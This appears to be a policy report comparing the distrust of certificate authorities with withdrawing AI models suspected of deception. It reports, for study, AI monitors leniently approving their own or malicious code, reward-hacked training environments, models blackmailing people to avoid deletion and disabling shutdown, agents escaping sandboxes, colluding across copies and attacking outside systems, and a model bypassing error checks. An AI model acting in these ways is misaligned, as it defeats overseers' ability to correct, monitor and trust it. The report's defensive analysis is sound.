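When a model rated code in a new conversation, a working piece of code would get a higher rating than a faulty one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated code it had written in its previous reply, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply. In another test, models' bias toward their own code made them five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in the project. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently help.

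Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The bias was strongest when the model had actually produced the work and the work was still in the conversation. A separate overseer that sees each action in a new conversation should therefore avoid much of the problem. A developer that tests an overseer only on prepared examples, and then has it check its own work, will overestimate how reliable it is. Khullar and colleagues thought the bias probably had different causes from deliberate collusion between scheming models, but a monitor that excuses its own actions does similar damage.

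Anthropic tested for favouritism more directly. It gave Claude models the same transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, attributed either to Claude or to another company's model. Mythos 5.1 scored them about 0.1 points more leniently, on a ten-point scale, when told that Claude was the author. It was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias of this kind. The effect is small, but the test changed only the label, which also had little effect in Khullar's experiments. The test does not show how Claude treats work that it recognises as its own without being told.

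The main objection to research on self-preference is that, on a hard question, a judge may favour its own wrong answer because the misunderstanding that produced it also makes it look right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes controlling for this by comparing how often a judge prefers its own inferior answer with how often it prefers a similarly inferior answer from an equally capable model. Only the difference counts as self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) applies the same concern to model families and cites earlier work in which judges still favoured their own family after researchers had adjusted for quality.

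An overseer may approve work it should have stopped either because it favours the author or because it makes the same mistakes as the model it is judging. Developers need different remedies for these problems, since hiding the author's identity may cure favouritism but will not correct shared mistakes.

Adding more AI judges helps only if their errors differ. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to agree with the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same behaviour did not. The AI judges' ratings of wordiness also correlated more strongly with answer length (0.87) than human ratings did (0.44). Agreement among several AI judges is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between an AI judge and a person.

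### Which past decisions to check again

After a developer stops trusting an overseer, the overseer's approvals need more attention than its alarms, because a person may already have investigated the alarms. Alarms that another AI system dismissed need the same attention as approvals. The developer should start with approvals of anything that can still do harm, such as running code or an agent's current access. An approved email sent months ago can wait, unless the recipient needs a warning.

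The developer also needs a date from which to distrust the overseer's decisions. If the overseer became untrustworthy after an update, its earlier decisions may be sound. But the developer can rely on that date only if it has evidence from outside the overseer's control. DigiNotar had no comparable evidence for its certificates.

Anthropic has already had to reconstruct checks that never took place. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The cause was a wrong setting rather than a deceptive overseer. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the same setting stopped the classifiers from recording suspicious conversations for later review.

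Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it could have Claude Sonnet 5 scan them. People then read 62 flagged conversations that were not part of deliberate safety testing and found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help. Reading flagged conversations can identify false alarms, but it cannot show how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed. To estimate that, people would also have to read a random sample of the unflagged conversations.

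Investigators need intact original records and, ideally, the overseer itself to test, but they may not have either. Henry reports that METR found alterations, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face breach. Neither METR nor OpenAI's own researchers could question the main model involved, because it was no longer available to them. A developer that withdraws an overseer should therefore keep an isolated copy. Investigators could then show it old cases with one detail changed, as AISI did with Mythos 5.

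### Models that the overseer trained or approved

If a developer used an overseer's scores as rewards in training, the overseer's errors may have shaped the new model, and switching the overseer off will not undo their effects. The developer may have to retrain the model from an earlier version. If the overseer only tested the finished model, the tests did not change the model, so the developer can repeat them with a different overseer.

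While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found flaws in its training environments that earlier checks had missed. Some tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and the training rewarded it for guessing one. When Anthropic audited all its training environments for computer use, it found that about half either encouraged cheating or left an accessible way to cheat. Anthropic had checked these environments with older models that were not capable enough to find some of the cheats. It later improved its checks but did not rerun them on the older environments.

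Anthropic removed the faulty environments from future training, but this could not undo their effect on Mythos 5.1, which cheated in about 15% of cases in new tests designed to measure the problem. None of the models used for checking had lied. A deceptive overseer that deliberately passed bad training tasks could cause similar damage, and the developer would be less likely to find it by accident.

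Doubt about one model can also spread to several later generations, much as doubt about a root certificate spreads to the certificates that depend on it. Opus 4.5 and earlier models helped to test Opus 4.6, and Mythos 5 helped to test Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic discovered that Mythos 5 had graded those tests dishonestly, it would have to reassess Mythos 5.1 and then any model that Mythos 5.1 had helped to approve.

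Unlike a certificate, a model can have several independent kinds of evidence in its favour. Anthropic's experts also read hundreds of transcripts for the Mythos 5.1 assessment, and outside organisations tested the model. If Mythos 5 were found to be untrustworthy, Anthropic could keep any conclusion that this evidence supported without Mythos 5's scores. To identify those conclusions quickly, a developer needs a record of which conclusions depended on which overseer.

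### Why a replacement may share the fault

The easiest replacement for an overseer is usually another model from the same developer, because it works with the existing software and lets the developer keep its own records private. But the replacement may share the overseer's flaws, since models in a family often learn from similar data by similar methods, and an older model may have graded a newer one's training. When Anthropic ran tests with a login screen and no password, every released Claude model it tested tried to get credentials every time. After a testing partner caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, a further search showed that Fable 5 had used the same weakness.

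The contrast between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 suggests that models in the same family do not always share a fault. Belonging to the old overseer's family is therefore a reason to test a replacement on the cases the old overseer got wrong, but not a reason to reject it without a test.

Tools that read a model's internal activity raise the same difficulty when they are built from the model they examine. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool made of two models. One turns internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Both start as copies of the model under examination, so they may inherit some of its faults. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborated their findings with other methods. Such checks would matter even more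 if the developer already suspected the original model of deception.

A model from another company would be less likely to share a fault that came from the original developer's training, but evidence on AI judges suggests it could still share more general biases. The developer would also have to show confidential records to a possible competitor. Human reviewers avoid some of these problems but cannot read everything. The developer may therefore have to stop some of the supervised work until it has a replacement overseer. In 2026 Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks while it built a new monitor, and kept some of that training paused until people could review it.

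### What a random sample can establish

Suppose an overseer approved 10,000 actions by coding agents before its developer stopped trusting it. An independent checker, assumed here to make no mistakes, re-examines 500 of them, chosen at random. Its chance of finding a wrong approval depends on how many of the 10,000 were wrong.

| Wrong approvals among the 10,000 | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
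|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

If all 500 actions turn out to be acceptable, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 60 of the 10,000 approvals were wrong. This is useful if the developer feared that the overseer had approved almost anything, but it is little reassurance if a single bad action could give an attacker control of the company's systems. If ten approvals were wrong, the checker would have to examine about 2,600 actions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, and 9,500 if only one was wrong.

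If the checker finds one wrong approval, the best estimate is 20 wrong approvals among the 10,000, but the plausible range runs from one to about 110. One wrong approval doesn't show that the overseer was deceptive. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 supervisor missed 9% of the simulated attacks in its largest test, and nobody suspected it of deception. Investigators would have stronger evidence if the overseer kept approving bad actions by one model while stopping the same actions by others. A random sample is unlikely to contain enough rare cases to show this pattern, so investigators would have to test the overseer directly.

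A real checker also makes mistakes. If it recognised only 80% of bad actions, its chance of finding at least one of ten would fall from 40% to about 34%. Finding none in the sample would then rule out only totals of about 75 or more wrong approvals. If it also raised a false alarm on 1% of acceptable actions, people would have about five false alarms to investigate in a sample of 500. The most serious case is a checker that shares the overseer's blind spot, because it could re-examine all 10,000 actions and still miss every bad one.

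Random selection prevents the overseer from predicting which approvals the checker will examine, but most of the checks may go to harmless actions. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 actions involved passwords, deleted data or changes to another model's training, and that all ten wrong approvals were among them. A random sample of 500 would include only about 50 of those 1,000 actions. Checking all 1,000 would take twice as much work and find all ten wrong approvals, if the checker could recognise them. The developer might be wrong about which actions are dangerous, so it should also check a random sample of the other 9,000.

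## The cases compared, and a procedure for AI

Root programs have removed CAs on evidence ranging from proven fraud to newspaper reports, and the removals have taken from a few days to three years. The table compares the main removals with three AI cases from 2026.

| Case | Proved | Only suspected | First sanction | Time to full removal | Exemptions | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
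| DigiNotar, 2011 | A hidden breach and rogue certificates | Rogue government certificates | Full removal | Days | Dutch government certificates, for a few days | None used |
| WoSign and StartCom, 2016 | Eight false dates and a hidden purchase | 56 more false dates, until WoSign admitted them | Refusal of new certificates | At least five months in Firefox | Existing certificates, but only some in Chrome | None used, but public comment on a draft |
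| Symantec, 2015–2018 | 127 faulty certificates and poor supervision | Faults among some 30,000 others | Compulsory logging | About three years | Google's and Apple's intermediate CAs | None, but public comment |
| DarkMatter, 2019 | A minor technical fault | Spying by its parent company | Full exclusion | Immediate | None, but the offer of a managed role | A committee inside Mozilla, which rejected the appeal |
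| TrustCor, 2022 | Shared officers with a spyware distributor | Risk of misuse | Refusal of new certificates | About three months in Chrome | Existing certificates in Firefox | None used |
| Entrust, 2024 | Slow revocation and broken promises | That it would handle a dangerous fault as badly | Refusal of new certificates | Up to 13 months after the cut-off | Companies that installed the root themselves | None used |
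| Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | Attacks on outsiders and deception of a maintainer | A hidden aim | AISI cut its own staff's access | No removal reported | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | High levels of deception in company tests | Similar conduct with customers | Cancelled release | Never on sale | Possibly internal use | None |
| Claude in the US government, 2026 | Open refusal of contract terms | Future interference with military systems | A ban with a six-month phase-out | About seven months | Military use during the phase-out | Two courts, which disagreed |

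### What recurs, and what does not fit

Concealment usually counted for more than the original fault. DigiNotar's silence and WoSign's denials did more to get them removed than the breach or the outdated certificates, and Entrust's broken promises mattered more than a missing web link. Comodo and DigiCert reported serious faults and kept their places in the root programs. ITLDC's *When a Certificate Authority Loses Public Trust* likewise argues that a CA can fix a technical mistake but that misleading its supervisors is a deeper problem. Concealment matters more because a root program sees only part of what a CA does and relies on the CA's reports for the rest, so one false report makes all the others less credible.

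Faults alone seldom led to removal. Serrano, Hadan and Camp analysed more than 1,300 incidents involving CAs in *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*. *Safeguarding Internet Trust* (2024) reports a major distrust event every 1.23 years on average, or about a dozen in fifteen years. The two counts cover different things, but they suggest roughly a hundred incidents for every removal.

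Several cases do not fit the pattern. Nobody showed that DarkMatter had concealed a fault in its work as a CA, and Symantec was more slow and careless than deceitful. Anthropic told the Pentagon openly what it would not allow, but received a harsher sanction than most of the CAs that lied. Mythos 5 did try to hide what it had done, but its developer apparently left it in use.

The CAs with many customers were generally removed in stages, partly because of their size. Staging also requires a way to tell which certificates to keep trusting and which to reject, and the suspect must not be able to falsify it. Google could use public logs for this with Symantec and Entrust, but nobody had a reliable way to do it for DigiNotar.

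Exemptions tended to go to organisations that could speak to a browser maker directly, such as the Dutch government and Apple. Grindal and colleagues point out that website owners and web users have no seat in the CA/Browser Forum. CAs represent the owners there, and browser makers represent the users. A small business that relies on an AI model has even less representation, because no similar forum exists in which anyone speaks for it.

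Appeals came late. DarkMatter waited more than seven months for an answer, and Anthropic's win in one court did not stop the Pentagon from replacing Claude.

### Where the comparison with CAs breaks down

#### No public log records a model's actions

An auditor who finds a false certificate can tell whom to blame, because a CA has signed it. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) explains how. Root CAs must list the intermediate CAs they create in a public database. If the signer of the false certificate is missing from that database, the root CA is at fault for creating an intermediate CA without listing it. If the signer is listed, the signer is at fault.

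An AI model does not sign what it produces, so a programmer who receives malicious code from an unfamiliar account cannot tell whether a person or a model sent it. AISI could trace the attack to Mythos 5 only because it held the transcripts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that existing incident reports draw largely on public data, which does not include an agent's written reasoning or browsing history.

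A public log of everything a model did would expose its users' private information. A developer could instead regularly publish a fingerprint of its records, computed with a hash function like those CAs use for signatures. Investigators could later confirm that nobody had changed the records since, and the fingerprint would reveal nothing about their contents. However, a system separate from the model would have to write the records, because a model that can edit them could falsify an entry before the developer computes the fingerprint.

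Someone also has to read the logs. Zeltser's *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* gives the example of the Croatian CA Fina, which issued twelve unauthorised certificates for a service run by the network company Cloudflare. Cloudflare's own alerts missed them, and an outside researcher found them in September 2025.

#### A retrained model may or may not be a new party

Mozilla judged DigitalTrust by who controlled it and would readmit WoSign only with new roots. Neither test is much help in deciding whether to trust a retrained model. The developer is the same, and the new model may have learned from much of the same material, but retraining can change a model's behavior far more than a new name changes a company's.

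Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, so it cannot show that the model's successors are free of that cause. The safest default is to treat a successor as the same party as the original model until its developer can show what has changed.

#### Other models may have the same fault

CAs can share a fault too. SSLMate traces Comodo's 2011 breach to Comodo's practice of letting resellers check who controlled a web address. Comodo ended the practice, but other CAs, including Symantec, continued it, and it contributed to Symantec's removal six years later. If the root programs had treated Comodo's breach as a warning about the practice, they might have caught Symantec's problem sooner.

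AI developers have more reason to look for shared faults. In AISI's comparison, the models that tried to deliver malicious code came from two developers, and Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents involving models from Meta and Google. They suspect that the common cause is training that favours finishing a task, though their evidence is indirect. A serious finding about one model is therefore a reason to test both related models and competitors' models.

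Many copies of a model can also run at once and help one another. AISI found that one agent in its July tests had left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that in the Hugging Face breach, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack. If a developer shuts down only the copy it has caught, other copies may keep working from the notes that copy left.

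#### The developer usually judges its own product

An AI developer deciding whether to withdraw a product it sells has a more direct conflict of interest than Google has when it judges rival CAs.

Even an honest developer can miss serious incidents in its own records. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in July 2026 and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic discovered a fourth incident in August because it was gathering records to prepare for an outside inquiry by METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

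Outsiders may also read the same evidence differently. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR's original review found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. The risk may still have been low, but a customer reading only that report would have been more confident than METR thought the evidence allowed.

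#### A scheming model might act during a notice period

Serrano and colleagues found that some CAs had business models that put selling certificates ahead of following the rules. The same financial interest makes a CA fairly safe to keep trusting during a notice period. Symantec and Entrust both sold their certificate businesses after browsers announced the CAs' removal, and issuing many forged certificates would have left them with little to sell.

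Unlike a certificate authority, a scheming model has no business to protect, and notice of its withdrawal may give it a reason to act while it still can. But the evidence that models resist withdrawal is weaker than some reports suggest. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating AI misconduct, discusses a test in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who were about to delete it. The model did so in 86% of runs when its instructions included a sentence telling it to consider what its situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals, and in 18% of runs without that sentence. Another study found that passages about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had almost no effect on whether it resorted to blackmail.

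But 18% is still a high rate for blackmail, and AISI has warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. A developer with good evidence that a model has a hidden aim should not assume it will behave as well after the announcement as before.

### From suspicion to a freeze

The procedure proposed here has seven steps: suspicion, preservation of evidence, a freeze on new uses, an independent inquiry, removal in order of risk, review, and readmission. Up to removal, each step burdens the model's users more than the one before it, so each should require stronger evidence.

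One credible report that a model has hidden its conduct should be enough to open a case, whether the report comes from a monitor, a customer or a stranger. Many cases will close quickly. The essay on warning shots lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a milder explanation. In one, models working on mathematics problems disabled their shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow shutdown. They stopped once researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the problems.

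The developer should then secure the evidence. AI Investigations, a site that publishes guides to investigating AI incidents, warns that stopping an agent can destroy evidence. Its playbook recommends revoking the agent's credentials first, then disconnecting it, then suspending it, and shutting it down only at the end. It also advises investigators not to begin by asking the agent why it acted, and to analyze the agent's answers rather than treat them as testimony. Shutting the agent down gradually matters most when the developer lacks complete transcripts. At a minimum, the developer needs the complete message history, a snapshot of the files the agent was working on and an isolated copy of the model.

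If the records confirm that the model deceived someone, the developer should freeze new uses without waiting to find out why. This freeze is harder to define than a refusal to accept new certificates, because every request to a chatbot is new. It could cover new customers, new kinds of task and new access rights. For example, a hospital's booking agent could keep making appointments, but the hospital could not connect it to the pharmacy. An AI overseer should also stop approving anything that people cannot undo. If the model is still attacking someone, the developer should cut it off at once, as browser makers did with DigiNotar.

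The freeze should last until the inquiry delivers its first report, which should have a fixed deadline. If the freeze expired automatically, a developer could get its model back by stalling.

Customers need to hear about the freeze directly. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* suggests telling the public whether access is paused, why there is an investigation, who is running it and when the next update will come. Officials and independent evaluators would get a much fuller account, and details that could help someone repeat the attack would go only to those who need them.

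### The independent inquiry

In July 2026 METR published a proposal for outside investigations of this kind. Investigators would need to run every model involved, try to reproduce its behaviour, obtain complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Their work would include finding out whether particular training runs had reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause.

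METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months and suggests starting with a narrower one to establish the basic facts. The first report could cover what happened, which models were involved and whether it was continuing. METR's investigation at OpenAI took six days on site, and its agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks with an option to extend. Confidential material need not prevent such inquiries. For the Mythos 5 inquiry, AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers on each side read the full transcripts and gave a larger group redacted versions.

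The model's motive matters more at this stage because it affects which remedy will work. A filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them may be enough for a confused model, but a model that intends to evade control will look for a way around the filter. The essay on warning shots classifies an action as misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm.

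The essay also describes how investigators can test for the difference. They asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, to add an automatic error check to some software and submit its work. The software was already full of errors, so the check blocked the submission. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check without fixing the errors. It did this less often as the investigators reduced the number of errors, which suggested that it was avoiding work rather than misunderstanding the task. They then let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. If it had been hiding the shortcut, it should have chosen a narrow review more often after taking the shortcut, but it never did. The investigators concluded that the model was lazy but found no substantial evidence of misalignment, and cautioned that they could easily be wrong.

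Who chooses the investigator also matters. *Safeguarding Internet Trust* criticizes the practice of letting CAs select and pay their own auditors, and compares it to the arrangements behind the Enron and Wirecard scandals. A developer should therefore agree on an investigator before anything goes wrong, with the approval of a public body such as AISI, and should not be able to veto publication of the findings.

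### Removal in order of risk

If the inquiry confirms serious deception and the developer cannot show that it has removed the cause, the developer should end the model's most dangerous uses first, including grading, monitoring or training other AI systems, where the model's influence could outlast it. Unsupervised work with passwords, money or running code should end next. Work that a person checks can continue longest, provided that person can recognise a bad result. Within each group, the developer should end unrecorded uses before recorded ones, much as Google first refused the group of Symantec certificates that was mostly unlogged.

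Some customers will be unable to stop using the model in time and will ask for an exemption. The developer should grant one only on evidence that comes from neither the model nor the developer. It should publish each exemption with an end date and apply the same terms to its own internal use. The first exemption for Dutch government certificates would not have met the evidence requirement, because it relied largely on DigiNotar's word. The developer should also collect customers' reasons for needing an exemption before the deadline, which DigiCert failed to do.

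Zeltser credits the survival of the web's trust system to short-lived credentials, public logs and active enforcement. Short-lived credentials would also help with AI systems. If a hospital's agent has to renew its access to the booking system every week, the hospital can cut off the agent by refusing the next renewal, even if nobody has a complete list of the places where the agent has access.

### Review and readmission

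Someone who did not impose the freeze should review it within days, and should review any removal once the inquiry has reported. Mozilla's committee asked only whether the decision on DarkMatter was reasonable. A reviewer of an AI withdrawal should examine the evidence afresh, because the developer may hold nearly all of it. The model should stay restricted during the review, but nobody should hold the appeal against the person who brings it.

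The developer is the obvious party to bring an appeal when a government or a rival's platform excludes its model, but customers have more reason to appeal when the developer withdraws the model itself. They should be able to contest the timetable or the refusal of an exemption, though their dependence on a dangerous model is not a reason to restore it in full. Employees and outsiders need a right to argue that the developer has done too little.

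The best argument for making WoSign wait was that new evidence takes time to produce, and the wait for readmitting an AI system should likewise depend on how long that takes. The developer should explain the cause of the deception, correct it, and let outsiders run tests that the old model had no part in designing or grading. Since a capable model might misbehave only when it expects to succeed, it should return to supervised work first. It could regain unsupervised work after building a record that it cannot alter. If nobody can find the cause, the model should stay in low-risk uses. The same conditions should apply to a successor, because developers replace models so often that a rule covering only the old one would soon have no effect.

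### How much notice to give

The developer still has to decide how long to leave the model in service while people find a replacement. The following illustration of that choice is this report's own, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose the developer removes the model after t days. The total cost is

r·t + C·e^(−t/τ)

Here r is the expected harm for each day the model stays in use, and C is the harm that removing it immediately would cause. τ (tau) is the time dependents need to move, defined as the number of days it takes for the harm from removal to fall to about 37% of C.

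Each extra day of notice adds r to the harm but also prevents (C/τ)·e^(−t/τ) of harm, because more people have moved by then. Total harm is lowest when these two amounts are equal, at a delay of τ·ln(C/(r·τ)). If r·τ exceeds C, even the first day adds more harm than it prevents, so the best delay is zero. The table assumes C is 100.

| Harm per day (r) | Time to move (τ) | Best delay | Total cost |
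|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 days | 72 days | 66 |
| 0.25 | 60 days | 114 days | 43 |
| 2 | 60 days | None | 100 |
| 0.5 | 20 days | 46 days | 33 |
| 2 | 20 days | 18 days | 77 |

A freeze that cuts r from 0.5 to 0.25 allows about 114 days of notice instead of 72 and lowers the total cost by about a third, before counting the cost of the freeze itself. Preparation helps even more, since the cost falls by half if customers have rehearsed a switch and can move in 20 days. It also makes notice worthwhile for the more dangerous model, which does 2 units of harm on the first day of notice. That day saves less than 2 units with τ at 60 days, but about 5 with τ at 20.

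The developer will rarely know r. If it thinks 0.5 and 2 are equally likely, it should use the average, 1.25, which gives a delay of 17 days. That is a poor compromise because the right delay is either 72 days or none, so a quick first inquiry could help a great deal.

The model also assumes that people move at a steady rate. Many of Symantec's customers waited until shortly before the deadline, and customers who do that gain little from longer notice. Adding r to C also gives harm to a stranger whom the AI system attacks the same weight as a loss to a customer who chose to use it. A developer that gives the stranger more weight should use a higher r.

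r is especially unlikely to be constant for a scheming model, because the announcement itself may increase the danger. In the first example, giving notice reduces the total harm by 34 units compared with immediate removal. If the announcement gave the model a 10% chance of doing 350 units of harm, the expected harm would be 35 units and immediate removal would be better. The developer could try to hide the date from the model, but an agent that reads staff email or the news might learn it anyway. It would be safer to work out the worst thing the model could do with its current access, and to take that access away before announcing anything.
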